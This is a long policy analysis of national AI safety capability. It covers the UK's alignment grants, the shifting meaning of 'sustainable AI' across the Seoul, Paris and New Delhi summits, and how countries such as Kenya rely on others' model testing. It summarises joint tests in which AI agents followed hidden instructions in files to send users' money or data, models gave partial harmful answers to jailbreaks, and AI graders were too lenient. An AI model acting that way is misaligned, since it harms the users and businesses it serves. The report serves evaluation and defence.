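Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein's alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, behaves according to a known probability distribution. The team will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether developers could use it to steer training towards models that behave as intended.

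These projects explore methods that may help with later, more capable systems. They would not help Belmar's minister decide whether to replace hospital software this winter. Some will be easier to judge than others. The Stanford team could find out fairly soon that its optimiser does not work on large models, which would be useful to other researchers, but it may take years to learn whether an economic framework for AI behaviour is useful.

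The first grants are less than ten months old, and the institute's account of them covers only what the researchers plan to do. When results come, the number of published papers will be weak evidence of the grants' value, since most funded academics publish something. Adoption of a method by the institute's own testers, or by a company that builds it into its models, would be better evidence because someone other than the method's author would have found it useful.

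The fund's future is uncertain. In February, the government expected to open a second round in the summer. By August, the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Universities that had built up alignment teams in the hope of a second grant would have to find other funding or let staff go.

### Whether testers should also hand out grants

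In July 2025, a parliamentarian asked the government how the AI Security Institute's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that the AI Security Institute researches the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). An institute can do this research with its own staff or by paying others, and it is not obvious that the same people should test models and choose whose research to fund.

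The best reason for one body to both test models and fund research is that testers know which unanswered questions are holding up their work. For example, they need better ways to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and a general research council might not rank that highly. Testers also know more than most funders about what companies are already doing. Turner reported that the Challenge Fund gave priority to work that would not happen without a grant. A funder can apply that rule only if it knows what work would happen anyway.

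But choosing grants takes up the time of people who are hard to replace. If a researcher spent two hours on each of the 800 applications, the first sift would take about one person-year. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can spare that time, but it would have been a serious loss for the American center, which had around a dozen people in 2024.

A more serious worry is about conflicts of interest, because the institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and also runs a fund that both companies help pay for. The money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's salaries, which limits the problem. The institute also published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra seven months after announcing OpenAI's contribution, so the funding did not prevent publication in that case. However, outsiders cannot know about any findings it decided not to publish.

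Alignment is also a small field, in which the best judges of a proposal often have ties to the applicants. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. This is not evidence of favouritism, and the institute's description of the selection process mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board but no role for the advisory board. But a public body whose main asset is its reputation for independence has more to lose from questions about such ties than an ordinary research funder does.

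UKRI, which already backs the Alignment Project, could hold the companies' contributions and make the final awards, with the institute's staff advising on which problems matter. That would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge and put some distance between the testers and the companies' money. The arrangement would suit small institutes even better, because they could influence research without running a grant programme.

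### The case for public money and its limits

Companies do a great deal of safety research themselves, but there are still reasons for taxpayers to fund more. One reason is independence, as Sunak argued in 2023. Another is that when a company publishes a discovery that makes every model safer, its rivals benefit without paying for the research. Companies therefore tend to spend less on such work than would be good for everyone, or keep the results to themselves.

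The Alignment Project counts somewhat against this argument, because several leading companies are paying for research that their rivals will be able to read. But the amounts are modest, with OpenAI's £5.6 million being less than a tenth of the institute's annual funding. The need is large if the institute's directors were right to doubt current safety techniques in their November letter.

Checking a product usually costs far less than making it, so a public budget much smaller than a company's may still be enough for evaluation. Sceptics say public budgets are too small to matter, and the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to a single British laboratory are worth about three times the institute's annual funding. Their objection is stronger for research into new safety methods, where the government is trying to make something itself and may need as much computing as a company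 would.

Pay is a bigger obstacle. The top salary reported for British testers below the senior leaders is £145,000, so 100 people would cost at most £14.5 million a year in wages, which the institute can easily afford. If it had to match a company's offer of, say, £2 million each, the bill would be £200 million, about three times its funding. The extra £120 million could therefore pay for many more people at government rates but only a few at company rates. Grants partly avoid this competition over pay, because an academic such as Ganguli can work on alignment without leaving Stanford or joining the civil service.

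Funding helps least when the obstacle is access. No increase in the institute's budget would have let it examine Mythos 5.1 in September. The same money would have achieved more if spent on studying open-weight models or on alignment research that needs no company's permission. A country with uncertain access would get a more dependable return by funding those first.

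## What sustainable AI development means and how it is tied to safety

In the opening paragraph of their statement at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers wrote that they had discussed how to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI and sustainable AI development". They did not define "sustainable AI development", and the phrase appears nowhere else in the statement. Politicians and companies at the summit used it, or the word "sustainability", in at least four senses.

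### Four senses of one phrase

In the most literal sense, sustainable AI development means a smaller environmental footprint. In paragraph 2.4, the ministers "encourage" developers and deployers to consider how much energy and other resources they consume. They also encourage companies to promote resource-efficient models, low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres, but set no target.

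Whether AI is becoming more sustainable in this sense depends on whether one measures energy per task or total consumption. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because people used AI more and gave it more demanding tasks. The agency expects all data centres together to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would be around 3% of the world's electricity. A company could do everything in paragraph 2.4 while its total consumption doubled. Before the Paris summit, more than 100 civil society groups called for something stricter, and one of their five demands was to "bring computing within limits", according to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO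 statement for the AI Summit*.

Sustainable AI development can also mean using AI to make progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on issues including poverty, health, education and climate. In this sense, a model that used a great deal of electricity could still count as sustainable if it helped doctors treat malaria. In paragraph 3.3, the ministers wanted developing countries to take part in joint efforts to reach the goals. They also committed themselves to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies", which will probably increase energy use.

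Sustainability can also mean that a society can withstand AI's effects on its jobs and information. The Seoul statement covers little of this. In paragraph 2.4, it welcomes work on retraining people to use AI, with the aim of raising productivity, but it does not mention false information.

Finally, "sustainable" can describe an industry that lasts. South Korea's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, told a business forum on the day the ministers met that safety was "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. He seems to have meant that customers will stop buying products they consider unsafe. At the same forum, 14 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Samsung, signed a voluntary pledge with "sustainable development and innovation in AI" as one of its three priorities.

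Resilience is the part of sustainable AI development closest to national safety capability, which includes warning voters about faked videos and preparing hospitals for attacks. The environmental footprint is the furthest from it, because a government can halve the electricity its data centres use without learning anything about what the models in them can do.

### The ministers' session and Korea's chips

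According to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, Lee, then South Korea's science minister, opened the day by promising to discuss "the necessary role of the government" in making development sustainable and society resilient to AI's side effects. Accounts of the session on sustainability and resilience are brief. The Korean account, in The Asia Business Daily, gives energy, the environment and employment as examples of the side effects discussed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists false information as a side effect, which the Korean account omits. Neither account records who proposed what.

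Paragraph 2.4 includes little about the government's role, which Lee had promised to discuss. The ministers encouraged developers and companies to act, and welcomed "collaborative efforts" on skills without naming anyone to lead them.

The mention of low-power chips is unusually specific for such a general text, and South Korea had a commercial interest in it. Its science ministry said the statement included the country's own vision for such chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). In January 2024, Lee had promoted K-Cloud, a project to put Korean AI chips into data centres. He said he had personally proposed it and that it would "secure references" for the chips, meaning a record of use to show later customers (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of Science and Technology*). The ministers'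 advice was sound, because low-power chips do save electricity, but it also helped the host country sell a product.

Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, raised AI's power consumption again in Paris and presented the Korean chips as a solution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. By June 2026, Korean AI chips were entering mass production and their makers had secured export contracts worth 46.1 billion won, The Asia Business Daily reported. The government was now calling the chips a foundation for "independent AI", an argument about relying less on foreign suppliers.

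### Paris puts the word in the title

The Paris statement of February 2025 uses "sustainable" in several senses. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories wanted faster progress on the UN Sustainable Development Goals, "sustainable growth" and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". They wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", which seems inconsistent with the session in Seoul nine months earlier.

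The United Kingdom and the United States had different reasons for not signing. A British spokesperson said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did not object to the environmental aims, since it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*). Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that policies for growth should come before safety.

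The summit produced some lasting work on AI's environmental footprint. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. It started with 91 partners, as France's Ministry of Ecological Transition announced in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). By 2026 the Sustainable AI Coalition had about 220 members and an online collection of their projects, and was preparing a guide for public buyers. It asks members for no money and has no legal status. Standards bodies published a joint roadmap for measuring AI's environmental impact in time for the Paris summit, and ITU (2026) issued an updated version for New Delhi. The IEA is also running its energy observatory.

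Companies hold much of the evidence these bodies need, a problem that testers also face. The IEA wants companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and ITU's *Closing the Gaps in Assessing AI's Environmental Impact* (2026) proposes ways to replace fragmented estimates with measurements. A minister who wants to check a company's claim about its electricity use may depend on that company as much as one who wants to check its safety report. Electricity use is easier to verify, though, because a grid operator can read a data centre's meter without the developer's help.

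### New Delhi changes the vocabulary

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "sustainable" or mention the UN goals by name. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers stress the importance of "energy efficient AI systems" and hope that affordable ones will widen access and speed up local innovation. The United States, Britain and China endorsed this wording. Countries can agree on efficiency more easily than on a limit on computing, because efficiency saves companies money.

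The meaning of "resilience" also changed after Seoul, where it had meant society's ability to cope with AI's side effects. The *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group led by India and France, applies the term to AI systems, including the computers, energy supply and institutions behind them. A resilient system in this sense can absorb rapid growth and keep delivering value. The playbook sorts countries into four types by their energy and ambitions. It advises "AI Foundation Builders", for example, to start with small models suited to a particular purpose and to invest in renewable energy and digital infrastructure over time.

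| Sense | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller footprint | Efficient models, low-power chips, cleaner data centres | Energy observatory, investment in "sustainable AI systems" | "Energy efficient AI systems" |
| UN development goals | Developing countries to join efforts to reach them | "Accelerating progress" towards them | Only "shared developmental aspirations" |
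| Resilient society | Retraining | Job observatories, work on reliable information | Retraining; "resilience" now describes AI systems |
| Lasting industry or growth | "Sustainability and resilience" in AI innovation | "Sustainable growth" | Secure AI as a basis for trust and economic benefits |

The working group's most concrete result so far is a competition to compress AI models, or make them smaller and cheaper to run. According to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge*, France, India, UNESCO and the coalition launched it at the summit. Teams started from one of three freely downloadable models, and the team that saved the most energy while staying above an accuracy threshold won its category. The organisers measured all entries on identical hardware. In July 2026 they named winners from an Indian military college, two Chinese institutions and the French consultancy Wavestone.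 Wavestone (2026) reports that its team cut resource use by 45% while maintaining performance.

### The argument from safety to development

The Paris signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In New Delhi, governments called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from the technology. They did not spell out the reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

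1. Serious failures of AI destroy people's trust in it.
2. People who have lost trust in AI adopt it more slowly.
3. Slower adoption holds back development.
4. Therefore, preventing serious failures helps development.

Surveys show that many people distrust AI, but not that failures are the main cause. Researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people were less trusting and more worried than in a 17-country study conducted before ChatGPT's release. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 43% had experienced or witnessed harms from AI, such as privacy losses or inaccurate results, which they think helps explain why people feel ambivalent. But the harms also included job losses,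 which may occur even when an AI system works as its buyer intended.

American surveys show the same pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that people worried most about misinformation, jobs and privacy, and less about threats to civilisation. National institutes mostly test for hacking, dangerous pathogens and loss of control, so even perfect testing could leave most of the public's worries unaddressed.

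A disaster might have a much larger effect than these everyday harms. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. That precedent supports the first two steps of the argument in the case of a catastrophe, though a government can close a few power stations far more easily than it can withdraw software that millions of people use.

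Surveys give the least support to the second premise, that distrust slows adoption. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, although younger people use chatbots more. Morning Consult also found that use kept rising after trust in the industry peaked in October 2025.

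Comparisons between countries give more support to the premise that trust increases use. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. But Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies may have more to gain from AI, which would encourage both trust and use. If so, building trust would not necessarily increase use.

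Defenders of the premise can reply that trying a free chatbot requires no commitment. Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, called trust and safe use "central to sustained acceptance and adoption", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). A hospital choosing a system for the next ten years may care much more about trust than a student who wants help with an essay. Use might also have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more. These replies are reasonable, but figures on chatbot use cannot confirm them. Opposition to AI is already visible where companies want to build data centres. According to the IEA, people there object mainly to electricity costs and environmental effects.

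Whether slower adoption holds back development depends on what people would have adopted. It is a benefit if a health ministry would otherwise have bought a system that misses tumours. But the IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equivalent to 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if energy companies and others overcame the barriers to using them. In its survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, but they were also held back by worries about privacy and cybersecurity, which better safety work could help with. The agency expects the economic growth from AI to be concentrated in rich countries, however, so poor countries might lose less from a delay than the argument implies. The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group is more hopeful, saying that AI's returns are often highest where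 resources are scarce.

The argument is also awkward because, if failures hurt development only by reducing trust, a government could protect development by concealing them. An institute that published a worrying test result would then be doing harm, even if the result was correct.

A simpler argument avoids this by leaving out trust. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, patients miss their treatment whatever the public thinks of AI. A country with only one large hospital would suffer most. Safety work directly serves the UN's health goal if testers and security staff can prevent some of these attacks. This argument gives no reason to think that safety will make an economy grow faster, but it does give a government a reason to publish bad test results so that hospitals can prepare.

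### Three objections to tying the aims together

There is little sign so far that sustainability and safety compete for money, though some people object that they compete for both money and attention. The Paris coalition does not ask for funding, and the people who plan power grids are seldom the people who test models. Competition for skilled staff is more plausible. PEReN, the French government's centre for digital platforms, led the evaluation of entries to the compression contest, and a safety institute could also have used its data scientists. Ministers' time is even scarcer, and in Seoul they had a single day for both subjects. Environmental campaigners think sustainability gets less attention than safety, and the Sustainable AI Coalition wants governments to discuss it "on the same footing as safety".

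A related objection is that a broad agenda dilutes work on the most severe risks. The summit texts are consistent with this, since the Paris statement omits the thresholds for severe risk that ministers discussed in Seoul. The British government's complaint about national security amounts to the same objection. Supporters of the broad agenda can answer that it brought in countries that would not have come to discuss frontier models alone, and that the institutes kept testing after Paris regardless of the declaration. Both points could be true. Dilution matters most for countries that have no institute yet, because their officials may take their priorities from the summit texts, while testers in London already have a list of models to work through. An official starting a new programme after New Delhi would find much more in the declaration about access and efficiency than about dangerous abilities.

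The most serious objection comes from countries that lack computing power or reliable electricity, which argue that they need access to AI before they need institutes to test it. A government that cannot reliably power its clinics has good reason to fund electricity before AI testing. The UN secretary-general warned in Paris of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that the African Telecommunications Union wants standards that reflect the realities of developing countries.

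But such a country may already be exposed to the risks. A criminal can attack its hospitals with a model that runs on another continent, so having no data centres does not protect it. It can also build some AI without copying a rich country's industry. UNESCO and the World Bank held a workshop in Conakry, Guinea, where African policymakers studied how to make AI more efficient and weigh its environmental impact, according to iAfrica. Smaller models would give them access sooner and at a lower cost. Safety work can start modestly too, for example with one or two people who know which hospitals use which systems and can pass on a warning from abroad. That would cost far less than a testing institute and need almost no electricity.

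### When a test needs electricity

Thorough testing uses computing power, so it adds to the footprint that developers and deployers should consider under paragraph 2.4. Belmar's engineers want to make ten attempts at each of their 40 hospital tasks, or 400 attempts. For a rough estimate, suppose a simple text query takes one watt-hour. The IEA reports that tasks in which a model works as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more. At a thousand times more, each attempt would use one kilowatt-hour and the whole test would use 400 kilowatt-hours. The world's data centres used about 15,400 kilowatt-hours every second in 2025, so the test would equal less than a thirtieth of a second of their consumption. If the estimate were a hundred times too low, the test would still equal less than three seconds.

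On a global scale, the conflict hardly exists. It could arise in a town where the engineers' computers share a weak grid with a clinic. The engineers could run the tests at night, or rent computers elsewhere if they could keep the tasks secret. They could also stop testing once the estimate was good enough. A fixed limit on energy would be a mistake, because criminals would not obey it and Belmar's minister might underestimate the danger.

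Sustainability and safety are harder to reconcile in efficient models. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Terms Resilient AI Challenge* required teams in the compression contest to release their compressed models for anyone to download. The judges tested each model on a single task and did not look for security flaws or harmful output. The organisers forbade winners to present their models as certified, but a clinic with little electricity might want to use one. Compression could weaken a model's safeguards without affecting its accuracy on the one task the judges measured. Governments could reduce this risk cheaply by running the same safety tests on each model before and after compression.

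Even with its safeguards intact, a compressed model with dangerous abilities could do harm, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. The three models in the contest pose little risk because they are small and far from the frontier. But teams had to document how they compressed their models, and others may be able to apply the same techniques to more capable ones. A model that once needed a data centre might then run on equipment that a criminal gang can afford. Belmar's hospitals might still have about half a year before a downloadable model caught up with the frontier, but more attackers could use it as soon as it appeared.

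## Whether a country can rely on the capability of others

Kenya is the only African member of the Network and by far the poorest of the ten. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that Kenya's safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Matching the British institute's £66 million a year would be hard to justify when the government also has clinics to equip, so Kenya will have to rely on other countries for some of its capability.

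A country can most easily rely on others for understanding AI risks, because researchers publish most of their work. Relying on others to find out whether a particular system is unsafe is harder, and relying on them to act is hardest. An engineer in London might discover that an AI agent hands over customers' money when it reads a message planted by a thief, but only Kenyan officials can tell Kenyan banks to stop using it. A country can also use another's capability only for as long as the other is willing to share it.

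### Four ways to borrow

Governments can share methods or results, test a model together, or have one state test on another's behalf. Under each arrangement, a country that relies on others must take something different on trust.

| Arrangement | What the borrower gets | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Software, test questions and advice | That the method suits its own languages and systems, which it can check by running the tests |
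| Sharing results | Findings about a model, perhaps before release | That the testers tried hard and left out nothing important |
| Testing together | A say in the design and a look at the raw output | That its partners did their share properly |
| Testing on its behalf | An answer to its own question | The tester's skill and honesty, and its discretion with whatever the borrower had to reveal |

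The lender also takes a risk. Britain risks little by sharing free software such as Inspect, but a list of working jailbreaks could help criminals if the borrower leaked it. The safest things to lend are also the least useful to a country without engineers. Corvia would learn nothing about any model just by downloading Inspect. Its minister could use a finished result immediately, but would have no way to check it.

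### Three joint tests

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. The American institute measured its accuracy at 96.4% and the Singaporean institute at 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared code and transcripts and found that the results differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and because they set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

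On a reading test, the two teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The British team gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The American team spent longer on the prompts and told it to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. A government that received only one of these scores could misjudge the model by more than nine points, even if no one had made a mistake.

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property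 and jailbreaks. Native speakers then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and weakest on jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between them would have learned something from the Kiswahili results that it could not have learned from English scores. Both models sometimes opened with a warning in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

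Translation alone did not make the tests suitable for every country. One prompt meant to catch copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that counted as a failure elsewhere could be lawful there.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led one half, in which agents used simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction to send someone's money or private data to a stranger. The agents did much worse than the chat models had. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. With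 156 tasks and a single run, a score of 46% has a rough 95% range of 38% to 54%, so gaps of a few points between languages could easily be due to chance.

The agents' apparent safety in Farsi was probably partly due to incompetence. They often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. The Canadian analysts expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

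Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the grades. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A country that used such a grader to save on staff would get its least reliable results in the languages for which it has the fewest alternatives.

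Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped these two models. Faults in the tests mattered more. For example, the instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

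The write-up also contains an error that a country relying on it could easily miss. In the detailed results, Model E got worse as the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) rose, and Model F barely changed. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, so an official who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one. Anyone who studied the charts would notice the error, but Kenya needs to employ someone who can do that.

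### The first joint guidance

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 members had agreed that testers should state their purpose in advance, report their uncertainty, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much information to share or how flexible a standard report form should be.

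The members finished their first guidance document in July, at their meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. According to UK AISI, it covers choosing an aim and a matching benchmark, making results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, keeping logs and finding faults. These are largely the tasks the institutes had struggled with themselves. The guidance could help Kenya even when it runs no tests, because officials can use it to work out what to ask about a foreign result, starting with how much the model was allowed to write and how the testers scored it. The members planned to work on agents next.

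### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises to see what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three.

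Kenya's part grew. In the second exercise, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped to analyse the hacking results. But the lead institute ran those ten tasks and scored them with its own tools. Kenya also can't learn much from only ten tasks. If an agent behaved safely in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of safe behaviour would run from about 19% to 81%.

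Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more money on the same terms would not close, because someone else would still decide what counts as harm and when to test again. They found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the evaluation or reuse the data. They recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, have direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately and reuse the material.

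The evidence is limited because the researchers worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. They also accept that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. Canada's case shows that wealth does not fully explain these roles. A rich country can sensibly leave a partner to run a model, provided it could run the model itself if the partner stopped.

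### What the lenders hold back

All three exercises used models that were already public, at least where the institutes have described them. A country that relies on others' capability would most want information about unreleased models, but countries with that information have good reasons not to share it.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes ask whether a useful piece of information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is unclear, they would decide case by case. If either is yes, they would withhold it from the Network, though they might still give it to one trusted ally.

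| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Unfinished safety research | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Forecasts of risks and abilities | Early access to models |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

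The main reason for caution about sharing test results is that the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. If information about an unreleased product circulated among ten governments, its developer might stop showing it to any of them. Test results can also help an attacker by revealing which dangerous uses are worth trying, and detailed elicitation methods can show how to attempt them.

Thurnherr set out to take the point of view of countries like the UK and the US, and the proposal is sensible from there, but it seems less generous from Kenya's. Kenya would receive what it needs to build a team and might eventually hear about models its citizens already use, but it would get no early warning. A country that shared its capability under Thurnherr's rules could say it had kept to the Bletchley plan for sharing results even if it never shared any before a model's release.

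A short warning might avoid the problem. "Patch this kind of server by Friday" reveals much less than a test report, and a Kenyan hospital could act on it. But the hospital would have to take the lender's word for it, as British businesses did when ministers warned them about Mythos.

### What allies get

Some countries can also turn to a bilateral partnership. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed one begun in May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information about frontier risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. (Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) They will also work on standards, hold regular exchanges on methods, and explore lending each other staff and coordinating tests.

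Canada and Kenya had similar roles in the joint tests, but only Canada can receive secrets through an intelligence alliance. The alliance's members have followed common rules for decades on who may read secret material, and Kenya could not gain such an arrangement by joining a network of AI testers.

Australia's agreement with Britain is less specific. The two countries will share expertise on new AI abilities and good testing practice, do research together and support the Network, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Australia is also in Five Eyes, so its officials may learn more than the agreement provides for.

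Such agreements suit countries that already have something to offer in return. Canada offers its strength in AI research, and Kenya could offer Kiswahili speakers and knowledge of local fraud, which the larger institutes lack. But Kenya would need a larger institute's help with every new model, while that institute would need Kenya's help with only some of its tests.

### The UN, Shanghai and Kenya's other memberships

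The United Nations serves the countries with no such ally. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, which China had drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It urges states to help developing countries gain skills, infrastructure and a voice in AI governance. The resolution is not binding, excludes military uses, and does not assign anyone to test models.

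In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, and scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel assesses existing research. Kenyan officials can use its work to decide which risks deserve attention, but they can't ask it to examine an AI agent that a Nairobi bank wants to buy.

In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. They included Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation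 Organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same audience that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam soon followed, signing the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), citing a foreign ministry briefing, reports that China had ratified the agreement by November and that the ministry counted 38 founding members. The ministry wants the new body to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building, but has not said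 whether that will include testing.

ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* lists Kenya among the African members of the organisation in Shanghai. Kenya also belongs to the Network, which Britain coordinates. In February 2026, it made a pact with Italy and India. The three countries want to launch 15 pilot applications that year and eventually reach 100 projects, in fields such as farming, health and education (New Kerala's *Italy-India-Kenya AI Pact to Drive Inclusive Innovation Across Africa* (2026)). Like the Seoul ministers' paragraph on developing countries, the pact is about making and using AI, and each new application gives Kenya's testers more to check.

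Kenya would be unwise to rely on China alone to assess a Chinese model, or on the United States alone to assess an American one, since each government wants its own companies to sell abroad. By belonging to both camps, Kenya could ask each about the other's products and compare the answers, if it had someone able to judge them. But each camp might become less open with a member that also talks to the other.

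Some experts would like a common system. In November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for coordinated safety tests whose results others could compare and review, and for testing tools that more countries could use over the long term. Zeng Yi, who works in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it. So researchers in the two camps can agree on the aim, but a common system would require the United States and China to show each other their findings.

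### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Andy Burnham said he was opening up the "capabilities and expertise" of the AI Security Institute to other countries. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he first proposed in September that Britain use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an honest broker. He now wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, based on his four principles. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

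The offer goes further than sharing software, but Burnham did not say which countries could apply, who would pay, or whether visitors would see unreleased models. Without those details, Kenya cannot know whether Britain would train its staff, answer its questions or only send it reports.

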